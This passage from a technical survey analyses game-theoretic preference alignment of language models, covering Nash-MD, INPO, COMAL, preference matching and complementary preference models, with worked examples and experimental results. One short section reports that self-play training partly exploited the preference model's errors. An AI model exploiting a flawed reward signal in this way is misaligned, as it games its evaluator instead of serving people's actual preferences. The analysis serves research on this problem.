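If there is a Condorcet winner, it beats any policy that sometimes gives another response. With small enough steps, its probability therefore rises every round, and the latest policy converges to it.

For three responses in a cycle, the product of their probabilities measures how balanced the policy is. The product is highest, at 1/27, when all three are equally likely, and it approaches zero as the policy abandons one of them. When the steps are very small, the logarithm of the product changes at the rate

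(sum of the three responses' payoffs against π) − 3 × (payoff of π against itself)

With majorities of 0.7 to 0.3, the three payoffs always sum to 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.5. The policy scores 1/2 against itself, so the product of the three probabilities grows at a rate of 1.5 − 3 × 1/2 = 0. Because the product stays constant, the policy moves around a closed loop without getting nearer to the equilibrium. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this as cycling around the equilibrium.

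Real steps have a finite size, so each one overshoots the loop slightly and the policy drifts outwards. In the worked example, the product fell from 0.03125 to 0.03119. This is consistent with *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026), which states that methods based on multiplicative weights diverge.

### The penalty and what it leaves behind

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, avoids the circling by solving the game with a drift penalty. If τ is the penalty coefficient and μ the reference policy, the equilibrium policy π* of this game satisfies

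π*(y) ∝ μ(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ)

The exponential is never zero, so Smith consistency can hold only approximately, and the question becomes how much probability lies outside the Smith set.

Suppose a fourth response, y4, loses to each member of the cycle by 0.48 to 0.52, and the reference policy gives all four responses equally often. Against any policy that gives the three members equally often, y4 scores 0.02 less than they do. Its probability is therefore exp(−0.02/τ) times that of each member, so y4 gets 11% of the total probability at τ = 0.02, 4% at τ = 0.01, and less than one in a billion at τ = 0.001. A response that loses by 0.1 to 0.9 would have negligible probability even at τ = 0.02. The result also depends on the reference policy. If it gave y4 a hundred times as often as each of the others, y4 would get 92% of the probability at τ = 0.02.

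### Nash-MD step by step

Each round of Nash-MD has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy. The mixture is geometric, meaning that it averages log-probabilities: π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture.
3. Update from the mixture by multiplicative weights: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

Self-play converges instead of cycling if every round also pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the penalised equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ and adds at most 2η², where η is the step size and τ is the strength of the penalty. A constant step size would leave a residual error because of the added term, so they shrink the step over time. After T rounds, the divergence is then at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies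 to the latest policy, so there is no need to store earlier ones.

The proof uses complementarity to set the mixture's payoff against itself to 1/2 and to show that the equilibrium policy earns at least 1/2 against any opponent once penalties are included. The two 1/2 terms cancel, leaving only terms that shrink. The proof that the equilibrium is unique also relies on the payoffs for the two orders summing to one.

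The guarantee is weak for realistic settings. At τ = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 12.5, which rules out very little. For the bound to ensure that at most 10 percentage points of probability were misplaced, the algorithm would have to run for about six million rounds. Their language-model version also departs from the theory. It takes a single gradient step per round instead of a full update, and it mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, because normalising over whole responses is infeasible. They leave the difference between token-level and whole-response mixing to future work.

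### Later algorithms

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) keep the penalty in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO) but let the policy play against itself instead of a mixture. They also prove a 1/T guarantee for the latest policy, provided that its log-probabilities stay within a fixed distance of the reference policy's. The main practical gain is data that is easier to obtain, because INPO's loss needs only the winner of each pair, while SPPO needs an estimated win rate for each response.

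A policy that converges to the penalised equilibrium can still lose to some opponent more than half the time. Wang and colleagues' magnetic preference optimisation removes this problem by training towards the penalised equilibrium, making the resulting policy the new reference, and repeating. In the example with y4 and τ = 0.02, each update of the reference multiplies y4's odds against each of the other responses by exp(−1), so its share falls from 11% to 4% to 2%. The penalised equilibria converge to the equilibrium of the original game, so the method recovers Smith consistency in the limit.

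COMAL uses the same loop and can plug in existing methods, such as INPO, to solve each penalised game. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the distance to the equilibrium never increases from one move to the next and that approximate solutions to each game are enough. But their convergence theorem assumes that some equilibrium policy can give every response that the initial policy can give. This holds for a lone three-way cycle but fails when there is also a response like y4, which the equilibrium excludes. The assumption may be stronger than necessary, since Wang and colleagues prove convergence without stating it. Moving the reference also makes the penalty less effective at its original purpose of keeping the policy close to responses that the preference model judges reliably. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues acknowledge this and report that training remained stable.

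Other methods change which opponent the policy responds to. A proximal, or prox, step evaluates each response against the next policy instead of the current one. This reverses the overshoot, so the policy moves inwards with each step. The next policy is not yet known, so an extragradient method approximates it by taking a trial step, measuring payoffs against the result, then repeating the step from the starting point with those payoffs. Training can also use several opponents at once, such as earlier versions of the model. If the payoff is the average win rate against them, the equilibria in which every player uses the same policy are the same as in the two-player game, so extra players change the path of training but not this target.

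### Self-play without complementarity

In self-play, both players choose responses that score well when shown first. In the preference game, the second player instead tries to lower the first player's payoff. These two aims are the same if the preference model's outputs are complementary. Otherwise, self-play is no longer a constant-sum game, and the target of training is a symmetric equilibrium, a policy that is a best reply to itself.

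In the four-response matrix from the discussion of Smith consistency, the model outputs 0.70 for the winner and 0.15 for the loser of each pair in the cycle, and the max-min solution always gives y4. Suppose a policy gives y1, y2 and y3 with equal probability, p in total, and gives y4 the rest of the time. Against this policy, each member of the cycle scores 0.45p + 0.52(1 − p), and y4 scores 0.48p + 0.50(1 − p). These scores are equal when p = 0.4, so the only symmetric equilibrium gives y4 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy's worst-case score under the model is 0.468, below the 0.480 that the max-min solution guarantees.

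Plain self-play does not reach this equilibrium either. Relative to a tie, a win within the cycle gains 0.20 and a loss costs 0.35. A standard result in evolutionary game theory is that play spirals outwards in rock-paper-scissors when losses cost more than wins gain, and the product of probabilities explains why. Consider the three responses alone, and let q be the chance that two draws from the policy give the same response. The three payoffs sum to 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.15 = 1.35, and the policy scores 0.425 + 0.075q against itself, so the logarithm of the product changes at the rate

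1.35 − 3 × (0.425 + 0.075q) = 0.075 × (1 − 3q)

The product keeps falling because q is at least 1/3, and greater than 1/3 whenever the probabilities are unequal. Reducing the step size does not help, because the payoffs cause the drift, not overshooting. If the reward for a win were larger than the penalty for a loss, the drift would reverse and the policy would spiral inwards.

On the outward spiral, the policy gives almost only y1, then almost only y3, then almost only y2, and each phase lasts about 1.75 times as long as the previous one. Adding y4 slows the rotation but does not stop it. During each phase, y4 scores 0.48 against the dominant response, which scores 0.50 against itself, so y4 becomes less likely. Unless y1, y2 and y3 start exactly equal, the policy in unpenalised self-play therefore ends up inside the Smith set but never converges. In practice, sampling would probably stop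 producing the rarest responses eventually, and the policy would get stuck on whichever response it was giving.

A penalty can stop the spiral, and the policy then settles on a mix with a large share of y4. The table assumes that training starts from a nearly even mix of the four responses.

| Method | y4's share, exact payoffs | y4's share, outputs of 0.70 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min solution | 0% | 100% |
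| Self-play, no penalty | Fades to 0%, no convergence | Fades to 0%, no convergence |
| Self-play, τ = 0.02, fixed reference | 11% | 37% |
| Self-play, τ = 0.05, moving reference | Approaches 0% | Approaches 60% |

The methods that repair circling thus lead the policy to the wrong equilibrium more reliably when the payoffs are not complementary.

High sums instead make the outcome depend on the starting point. In the earlier game with a better and a worse cycle of three, each cycle scores 0.583 against itself, but the better one scores only 0.52 against the worse. A policy that gives only the worse cycle would therefore lower its score by switching to the better one. If the responses within each cycle start equally likely, self-play ends entirely on the better cycle when that cycle starts with more than 38% of the probability, and entirely on the worse one when it starts with less.

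A strong enough penalty restores a single equilibrium. Suppose the two outputs for every pair sum to within δ of some common value, counting a response paired with itself as twice its diagonal output. The uniqueness argument of Munos and colleagues then still holds if τ is larger than δ/2. For the matrix above, δ is 0.075, so any τ above 0.0375 guarantees a single equilibrium. At τ = 0.008, δ would have to be below 0.016. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

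INPO's loss avoids the problem in principle. Both responses in a pair come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be shown first, and the loss depends only on the model's average verdict over the two orders. These averages are complementary. In the matrix above, they are 0.775 and 0.225 within the cycle, and y4 has probability only because of the penalty. In practice, the implementation trains on the overall winner and loser of a knockout tournament among eight responses, which are not two random draws. Ties go to the first response, and if the eight contain a cycle, the winner can depend on the bracket.

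### What the experiments measure

The early experiments used models much weaker than today's best. Munos and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, with payoffs from a three-billion-parameter preference model trained on 92,820 human comparisons. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results on 2,000 samples per pair of policies. The best Nash-MD policy trained against a mixture of mostly the current policy and a small share of the reference policy. It beat the policy from ordinary reward training 59.8% of the time and the one from pure self-play 59.2% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the fixed starting model did so 94.3% of the time, but it won only 14.8% of comparisons with the reward-trained policy.

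Pure self-play beat reward training 74.1% to 25.9% when judged by the preference model used in training, with penalties included, but lost narrowly, 48.9% to 51.1%, when judged by PaLM 2. Training had partly exploited the preference model's errors. A guarantee of convergence to that model's equilibrium cannot prevent this.

PaLM 2's comparisons of the 14 policies contain a loop. Reward training beats self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beats an averaged version of another Nash method 51.2% of the time, and that version beats reward training 51.0% of the time. Each win rate has a sampling error of up to 2.3 points, so the loop may be due to chance. It is also a loop between policies rather than responses. We can't use these win rates to check for position bias, because the two rates for every pair of policies sum to exactly one, which would almost never happen if the two orders had been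 sampled separately.

Three rounds of SPPO on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.1% to 28.5%, and Llama-3-8B's from 22.9% to 38.8%. Wu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with identity preference optimisation, which fits the difference between two responses' win rates. After the third round, that model beat the SPPO model when judged by PairRM, the preference model used in training, but scored only 20.1% on AlpacaEval. They attribute this mismatch to PairRM's bias towards longer answers.

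INPO's experiments come closest to testing whether general preferences matter, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran the same algorithm with payoffs from a Bradley-Terry reward model and from a pairwise preference model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for models that started from the same version of Llama-3-8B, which itself scored 16.0%.

| Training method | Reward model | Preference model |
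|---|---|---|
| Repeated direct preference optimisation | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Not run | 32.8% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% |

Switching to INPO with the reward model gained 9.3 points even though the payoffs contained no cycles, so most of the improvement must come from something other than cycles. The preference model added another 5 points, which could be due to cycles but could equally be due to better accuracy, since it also scores higher on a standard test of reward models. INPO scored 1 to 2 points lower without the penalty.

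Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on safety prompts and scored the harmfulness of its answers with a separate cost model, where lower is safer. The score fell from 6.4 to −11.4 after three rounds of self-play with a moving reference, but only to −4.2 after training on the same number of prompts without self-play. They conclude that a policy trained against a fixed opponent overfits to that opponent. On a general benchmark suite, Llama-3-8B improved only from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds.

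None of these four studies counts cycles among the trained model's responses or checks whether the preference model's outputs for the two orders sum to one. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues tested convergence directly on a synthetic game with three responses. COMAL reached the equilibrium, while multiplicative weights, SPPO, INPO and repeated direct preference optimisation did not. The game must contain a cycle or a tie, because multiplicative weights with small steps would otherwise have converged to the Condorcet winner. On real prompts, COMAL's versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B won at least 60.2% and 56.8% of comparisons, respectively, against every rival method. The preference model that defined the game also judged these comparisons, so the win rates show progress in that game but not whether people would agree.

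## Can an equilibrium policy reflect how opinion is divided?

Suppose 51% of people prefer y1 to y2, and there are no other responses. Then y1 is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy gives it every time, and the other 49% never see the answer they prefer. Reward training without a drift penalty leads to the same policy. Preference cycles lead to mixed policies, but each response's share then depends on the margins between the other responses, not on how many people favour it.

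### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose a different target. A policy achieves preference matching if each response's probability is proportional to its exponentiated reward:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y'))

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the policy's probabilities for two responses are in the same ratio as the shares of people who prefer each over the other. If there are only two responses and people split 51–49 between them, the policy gives them with probabilities 51% and 49%.

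They want this mainly because proportions matter to people who make decisions with a language model's help. For example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80. They also argue that ignoring minority opinions is unfair, and cite evidence that language models often put over 99% of the probability on the dominant opinion. They want preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer.

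The usual drift penalty does not make a policy reflect how opinion is divided. With penalty coefficient β and a reference policy that treats two responses equally, reward training gives a policy whose odds of choosing one response over the other are the odds that people prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, note that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 split in preferences becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. A 51–49 split becomes 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01. The preference game with a penalty also exaggerates the majority's share. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, it gives y1 78% of the time.

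Unlike the equilibrium policy, preference matching is not independent of clones. If y1 comes in two wordings that people like equally, the three responses each get about a third of the probability, so y1's total share rises from 51% to 68% although nobody's opinion has changed.

### Why no simple payoff produces it

Shi and colleagues ask whether some choice of payoffs could make the preference-matching policy the equilibrium. They consider any target policy π* that gives all n responses positive probability, and they require it to be the game's only solution. They assume that:

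- A response earns the same constant C against itself, whatever the target and however large n is.
- A response y earns f(π*(y) / π*(y')) against a different response y', where f is a smooth function that does not depend on the target or on n.

The second assumption reflects what developers can learn from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference probability gives the ratio of two target probabilities, but finding the probabilities themselves requires a sum over every possible response. Shi and colleagues prove that no C and f satisfy these conditions for every target, so no smooth payoff map Ψ achieves preference matching.

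A simple attempt to match the division of opinion gives each response a payoff of 1 against itself and, against any other response, a payoff equal to the probability that it is preferred. If two responses split opinion 51–49, the equilibrium policy is exactly 51–49. But with three responses and a target of 50%, 30% and 20%, the equilibrium policy is 56%, 31% and 13%.

The proof has three steps:

1. If the target is the only solution and gives every response, it must earn the same payoff against each response the opponent could choose.
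2. This must hold for every target. Moving a little probability from one response to another must therefore change the payoffs against any two other responses by the same amount. That forces x × f(x) to have a constant slope, so f(x) = a/x + b for some constants a and b.
3. With this f, the target earns b + (C + (n − 1)a − b) × π*(y) against y. This is the same for every y only if b = C + (n − 1)a. Since neither f nor C may depend on n, a must be zero. Every payoff then equals C, and every policy is a solution.

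The last step also shows that we can avoid the theorem by letting payoffs depend on n, with C = n − 1 and f(x) = −1/x. For the 51–49 split, a response earns 1 against itself, y1 earns −49/51 against y2, and y2 earns −51/49 against y1. The 51–49 policy then averages zero against either response. This is impractical for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible texts of 100 tokens, so training would almost never sample the pairs of identical texts that earn the payoff of n − 1.

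The theorem covers only games without a drift penalty. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) solves one case with a penalty. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, payoffs are log-odds, and both players have a drift penalty with coefficient 1, the equilibrium policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r). If the reference policy gives all responses equal probability, this is preference matching. The theorem also leaves open whether a payoff map that is continuous but not smooth could work, and it does not apply to methods that don't involve a game.

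### Matching through the penalty

Entropy is a measure of how spread out a policy is, equal to the average of −log π(y). Xiao and colleagues replace the drift penalty in reward training with an entropy bonus, so the policy maximises the average of

r(y) − log π(y)

This bonus achieves preference matching because, if π* is the preference-matching policy, r(y) equals log π*(y) plus a constant. The objective is therefore a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π*, so it is largest when π = π*. They also prove that any other bonus that depends only on π(y) and achieves preference matching can differ from this one only by terms that do not affect the solution.

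Applied literally, the method made OPT-1.3B, a small open model, produce unreadable text. Its perplexity, which is low for fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this happens because there are so many meaningless strings. If one good answer were preferred 999 to 1 over each of a million nonsense strings, a preference-matching policy would still produce nonsense 99.9% of the time. Their modified version heavily penalizes meaningless responses and matches preferences only among the rest. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B.

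Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but separate its influence from the entropy bonus. Their solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

where α sets the size of the bonus and β the pull towards the reference policy. Setting α = β gives ordinary training, while α = 1 gives preference matching weighted by the reference policy. In their experiments with Mistral-7B, values between these two worked best, because quality fell as α grew.

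Both methods start from reward scores, so they discard cycles. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues define a target for cyclic preferences called group preference matching, which aims at fairness between subgroups. They prove that exactly one distribution meets this target and that standard reward modelling does not produce it.

### Matching first choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a policy that gives each response with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise data cannot determine these shares. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. People are evenly split on every pair, and nobody ranks b first. If the halves instead rank them b, a, c and c, a, b, people are still evenly split on every pair, but half of them rank b first.

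Pairwise data does give an upper limit. Anyone who ranks y first also prefers it to its strongest rival, so y's share of first choices is at most

u(y) = the minimum over other responses y' of P(y ≻ y')

Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to u(y). This reproduces the 51–49 split exactly. It is less accurate for the earlier population in which A, B and C form a cycle with two-to-one majorities, while 40% of people place D first and 60% place it last. There, u is 1/3 for A, B and C and 2/5 for D, so the policy gives D 28.6% of the time and each of the others 23.8%. The first-choice shares are 40% and 20%.

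The method guarantees every response at least 1/Σu of its share, which is 71% here. But no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of each share for every population with M responses, so with 100 responses the general guarantee is at most 2% of each share. A group that makes up a share w of the population can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

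Proportionality is incompatible with Condorcet consistency, which gives a Condorcet winner backed by 51% all the probability and leaves none for the favourite of the other 49%. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter β, multiplying each u(y) by exp(βu(y)) before rescaling. As β grows, the policy approaches the minimax rule, which the Leader follows in the game with sequential moves. That rule is Condorcet consistent, but in the population above it always gives D.

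One test of the trade-off used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Reward training and the preference game both beat a random choice of film about 78% of the time, but gave no probability to at least one group's favourite. The proportional policy won only 60% of the time, but gave every film at least 49% of its share on average. A language model trained on simulated colour preferences was much less proportional. The proportional version beat the original model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for direct preference optimisation, but gave the worst-served colour only 9% of its share.

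### Resampling from the previous answer

Koriyama and Liang's method builds a policy from repeated replacement. It starts with an answer x from the reference policy, then draws a new answer y with probability

P(x → y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) is large when people prefer y to x, for example the log-odds. Repeating the step produces a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before it. The aligned policy is the chain's long-run distribution. With Bradley-Terry preferences and log-odds, this is again the reference policy times exp(r), so an even reference policy gives preference matching.

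The method always converges, even when preferences contain cycles, and it converges faster when the payoffs are closer to a difference of scores. For the three voters with rotated rankings, each step shrinks the distance to the long-run distribution by at least 31%. Koriyama and Liang prove that when cycles are weak, the result nearly coincides with the equilibrium of the penalised game. As in the game with log-odds payoffs, a constant position bonus on the log-odds does not affect the chain, because rescaling the probabilities cancels it.

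However, the method is neither Condorcet nor Smith consistent, because every response the reference policy can give keeps some probability. A developer also needs a model that samples a new answer conditional on the previous one.

### Several answers to choose from

Several answers might satisfy people who disagree when no single answer can. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) let the model give k answers and the user pick one. They study how often the user likes at least one of the k answers as much as any given rival answer. The best possible guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is two-thirds for two answers and 90% for nine.

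Drawing several answers from the equilibrium policy does not reflect how opinion is divided. If 51% of people prefer y1 and 49% prefer y2, ten draws give y1 ten times. Cai and Zheng instead define a game with k + 1 players, in which a player wins if a random person strictly prefers its response to all k others. They train a policy to be a best reply when all the other players use it too.

Suppose k + 1 players each draw a response from the same policy. A person can prefer at most one of these responses to all the others, so each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. If the policy is an equilibrium, no rival response can win more often than that against k draws from it. At least k/(k + 1) of the time, then, the k draws include one that the user likes at least as much as the rival. For k = 2 and a 51–49 split in favour of y1, the equilibrium policy gives y1 50.5% of the time, and two draws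 include a person's favourite 75% of the time.

The policy's probabilities are not proportional to the split in opinion. An 80–20 split leads to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, because the method gives the minority extra weight to make sure its answer appears. A policy trained to give k answers also has a weaker guarantee, 1/(k + 1), if the user sees only one of them. For k above 1, no general theorem shows that self-play converges in this game.

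### Majority or proportional output

The population with A, B, C and D shows what each method gives up. The reference policy is uniform. The one-answer column counts ties as half a win. The two-answer column shows how often a person likes one or both of two draws at least as much as the rival answer that lowers this rate the most.

| Method | A, B and C, each | D | Worst case, one answer | Worst case, two answers |
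|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 33.3% | 0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Preference matching, Bradley-Terry scores | 27.3% | 18.2% | 48.2% | 73.2% |
| Markov chain, log-odds | 27.9% | 16.4% | 48.4% | 72.0% |
| Kim and colleagues' policy, β = 0 | 23.8% | 28.6% | 47.1% | 77.5% |
| Cai and Zheng's policy, k = 2 | 24.7% | 26.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |

Koriyama and Liang object that the preference game is too pessimistic and may be the wrong objective for a language model, because it assumes an adversary who always picks the most damaging alternative. Users don't behave that way. In the table, guarding against such an adversary leaves 40% of people with no chance of seeing their favourite answer and raises the worst-case win rate by at most three points.

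One argument for majority output is that proportional output shows people answers that most of them reject. Here, 60% of people rank D last, yet the proportional methods give it between 16% and 29% of the time. Proportional output also doesn't match answers to the people who want them, because each user gets a random draw. If a majority share t of people prefers one of two responses, always giving that response pleases t of them, while a proportional policy pleases t² + (1 − t)². For an 80–20 split, that is 80% against 68%. A user who sees only one answer is therefore usually better off with the majority's. The case for proportional output is stronger when users see several answers, or when the concern is the combined effect of millions of answers on public opinion.

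The choice also depends on why people disagree. If everyone shares the same preference but labellers make mistakes 20% of the time, preference matching gives the worse answer 20% of the time, while always giving the majority answer removes the errors. Xiao, Li and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between annotators as a sign of diverse preferences. Slocum and colleagues cite the same rate in their training data, but attribute much of it to random noise. A preference model trained on one label per pair cannot distinguish noise from real disagreement, because both can produce the same 80–20 split. Asking the same annotators again would help, since people with settled opinions would mostly repeat their answers and careless ones would not.

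## How can a preference model be made complementary without losing its cycles?

A model that gives 0.70 to the winner and 0.15 to the loser of each pair in a cycle can lead to a policy that always produces the one response outside the cycle. Developers can repair the model without retraining it by running it on both orders of every pair and combining the two scores. They can also use a model whose design guarantees complementarity. Both approaches keep the cycles, while other methods treat them as noise and remove them.

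### Averaging the two orders

M(y, y') is an estimate of how often people prefer y to y', and so is 1 − M(y', y). Symmetrisation replaces both with their average:

M̄(y, y') = [M(y, y') + 1 − M(y', y)] / 2

The averages for the two orders always sum to one, and a response against itself gets 1/2. For example, outputs of 0.70 and 0.15 become 0.775 and 0.225. In the earlier game with four responses, each member of the cycle scores (0.5 + 0.775 + 0.225) / 3 = 0.5 against an even mixture of the cycle, and y4 still scores 0.48. The equilibrium policy again gives y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each. In the game with high sums, 0.85 and 0.40 become 0.725 and 0.275, and the policy draws only from the better cycle.

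Once the outputs are complementary, Smith consistency requires only that the model pick the correct majority winner for each pair. The average of M(y, y') and 1 − M(y', y) exceeds one half exactly when M(y, y') is larger than M(y', y), so the winner is whichever response scores higher when it comes first. This can recover the right winner even when the model's preference changes with the order. For example, if the model outputs 0.85 for A over B and 0.65 for B over A, it favours whichever response comes first, but the average is 0.60 for A.

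Averaging cannot remove every error. If e(y, y') is the error in M(y, y'), the error that remains is

[e(y, y') − e(y', y)] / 2

Averaging the model's score for one order with 1 minus its score for the other cancels a bonus for the first position, because the bonus adds the same error in both orders. This averaging doesn't remove a bias towards long answers. If the model overrates the longer answer by 0.1 wherever it appears, the errors in the two orders are +0.1 and −0.1. Subtracting the second score from 1 turns its error into +0.1, so the average is still wrong by 0.1. The remaining error is never larger than the larger of the two original errors, so averaging cannot weaken the earlier guarantee on the worst-case win rate.

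A developer can also average the log-odds over the two orders, giving [L(y, y') − L(y', y)] / 2, where L(y, y') is the log-odds of M(y, y'). In the order-effect model, the log-odds are d + b in one order and −d + b in the other, where d is the true value. Half the difference is d, so a constant log-odds bias cancels exactly. The table uses the earlier example with b = 1, in which the raw outputs led to a policy that always gave D.

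| Comparison | True share | Output, two orders | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner against loser, within the cycle | 0.881 | 0.953 / 0.269 | 0.842 | 0.881 |
| Member of the cycle against D | 0.525 | 0.750 / 0.711 | 0.520 | 0.525 |

Both averages keep D out of the policy. They always give the same winner for a pair, because each favors y exactly when M(y, y') is greater than M(y', y), but they can give majorities of different sizes. If M(y, y') is 0.999 and M(y', y) is 0.60, averaging probabilities gives y a majority of 0.70, while averaging log-odds gives 0.96 because the extreme output dominates that average. Written verdicts of 1 and 0 have infinite log-odds, so only the average of probabilities works for them.

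### One random order or both

Symmetrisation doubles the number of model runs. For five responses, the ten pairs need 20 runs instead of ten. Another method keeps it at ten by showing each pair once in a random order, using M(y, y') if y comes first and 1 − M(y', y) if it comes second. The expected payoff equals the symmetrised one, but a single draw can be far from it, because the two possible payoffs differ by |M(y, y') + M(y', y) − 1|. If the model outputs 0.70 with y first and 0.15 with y' first, the payoff is 0.70 or 0.85. If it outputs 0.85 and 0.65, the payoff is 0.85 or 0.35, so the order decides the winner. If all three pairs among three responses are like this, random orders produce a false cycle 25% of the time.

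Random orders can still make better use of a fixed budget, because they leave room for more opponents. Suppose a developer estimates a response's win rate from N runs against independently drawn opponents. Let V be the variance of the symmetrised payoff across opponents. Let G be the extra variance from the random order, which is the average of (sum of the two outputs − 1)² / 4. The variance of the estimate is then:

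- 2V / N with N/2 opponents in both orders
- (V + G) / N with N opponents in one random order each

One random order is more precise if G is smaller than V. When a member of the cycle above faces an even mixture of the cycle, V is 0.050 and G is 0.004, so one random order is much more precise. The opposite is true when the judge is strongly biased. About nine in ten of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on summaries depended on the order, which would make G about 0.21 and V at most 0.03.

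The random payoff is correct only on average, so it suits training steps that average payoffs. A step that picks the best and worst of five responses, as SPPO does, will sometimes pick a response because the random order favored it.

### Scoring responses as vectors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which is complementary by design and can represent cycles. They argue that the outputs of ordinary pairwise models remain highly asymmetric even when responses are shuffled during training. The General Preference Model reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but outputs several numbers instead of one.

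The numbers come in k pairs, or blocks, written a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on. The model computes the log-odds that people prefer y to y' as

s(y ≻ y') = Σ [a(y) b(y') − b(y) a(y')]

with one term for each block. Swapping y and y' reverses the sign of every term, so the model, like a Bradley-Terry model, is complementary even before training. In matrix form, the score is the inner product of Rv(y) and v(y'), where v is the whole vector of numbers and R rotates each block by 90 degrees. R is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. If every response has the same value of b in a single block, the score reduces to a difference in a, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

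One block is enough for rock-paper-scissors. Place three responses at equal distances around a circle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The score of A over B is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The scores of B over C and C over A are also 0.87. The logistic function of 0.87 is 0.70, so each response beats the next by 70 to 30. In the full model, a component that takes only the prompt as input scales each block up or down, which makes the majorities larger or smaller.

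Zhang and colleagues prove that such vectors can reproduce any table of log-odds in which S(i, j) = −S(j, i). Their proof uses one block per response. Response i has an a-value of 1 in block i and 0 in every other block, and its b-value in block j is −S(i, j)/2. When i is scored against j, blocks i and j each contribute S(i, j)/2, and the other blocks contribute nothing. The vectors therefore act as a lookup table that grows with the number of responses. The trained models have between one and four blocks, so the theorem does not guarantee that they can represent every pattern of preferences.

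Reading each response separately also saves time. Comparing all pairs of K responses takes K runs of the network plus some arithmetic, whereas a symmetrised pairwise model needs K(K − 1) runs. For 11 responses, that is 11 runs instead of 110. However, the network never processes two responses together, so it cannot check one directly against the other.

### A ranking on top of a cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that this model, with only one block, can represent a cycle or a Condorcet winner that beats every response in it, but not both. With one block, the sign of the score depends only on the angle between the two responses' vectors, and each response beats those in the half-circle anticlockwise from it. If D beats A, B and C, all three must lie in one half-circle. Responses within a half-circle have a clear order, so they cannot form a cycle.

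Two blocks solve the problem. The first places A, B and C on the circle and D at its centre, so D ties with each of them. The second places A, B and C at (1, 0) and D at (0, −1), so D beats each of them by the same score, and A, B and C tie with one another.

Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of blocks there is a cycle that rules out a dominant response. Their proof places the cycle on the same circle in every block and shows that no other vector beats all its members. This covers only one way of representing the cycle, which would also fit in one block and leave the others free.

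A narrower claim does hold. Take five responses, each of which beats the next two by equal margins. Reproducing these margins exactly takes two full blocks. Each response scores zero on average against an even mixture of the five, and in a two-block model with these margins, this is possible only if the five vectors average to zero. Any new response then also scores zero on average against the mixture, so it cannot beat all five. If a sixth response does beat all five, a model with only two blocks has to distort either the margins or that response's wins.

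Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary reward to the vector score:

s(y ≻ y') = r(y) − r(y') + cyclic score

The reward difference and the cyclic score both change sign when the two responses swap places, so the model is complementary. Because the cyclic score is bounded, a response with a large enough reward is preferred to every response in a cycle. The design uses a known result that any complementary table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a ranking and a remainder. Each response's ranking score is its average log-odds against all the responses, itself included, and the remainder averages zero for every response. In the example below, the ranking scores of A, B and C are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2.

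| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C over A | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

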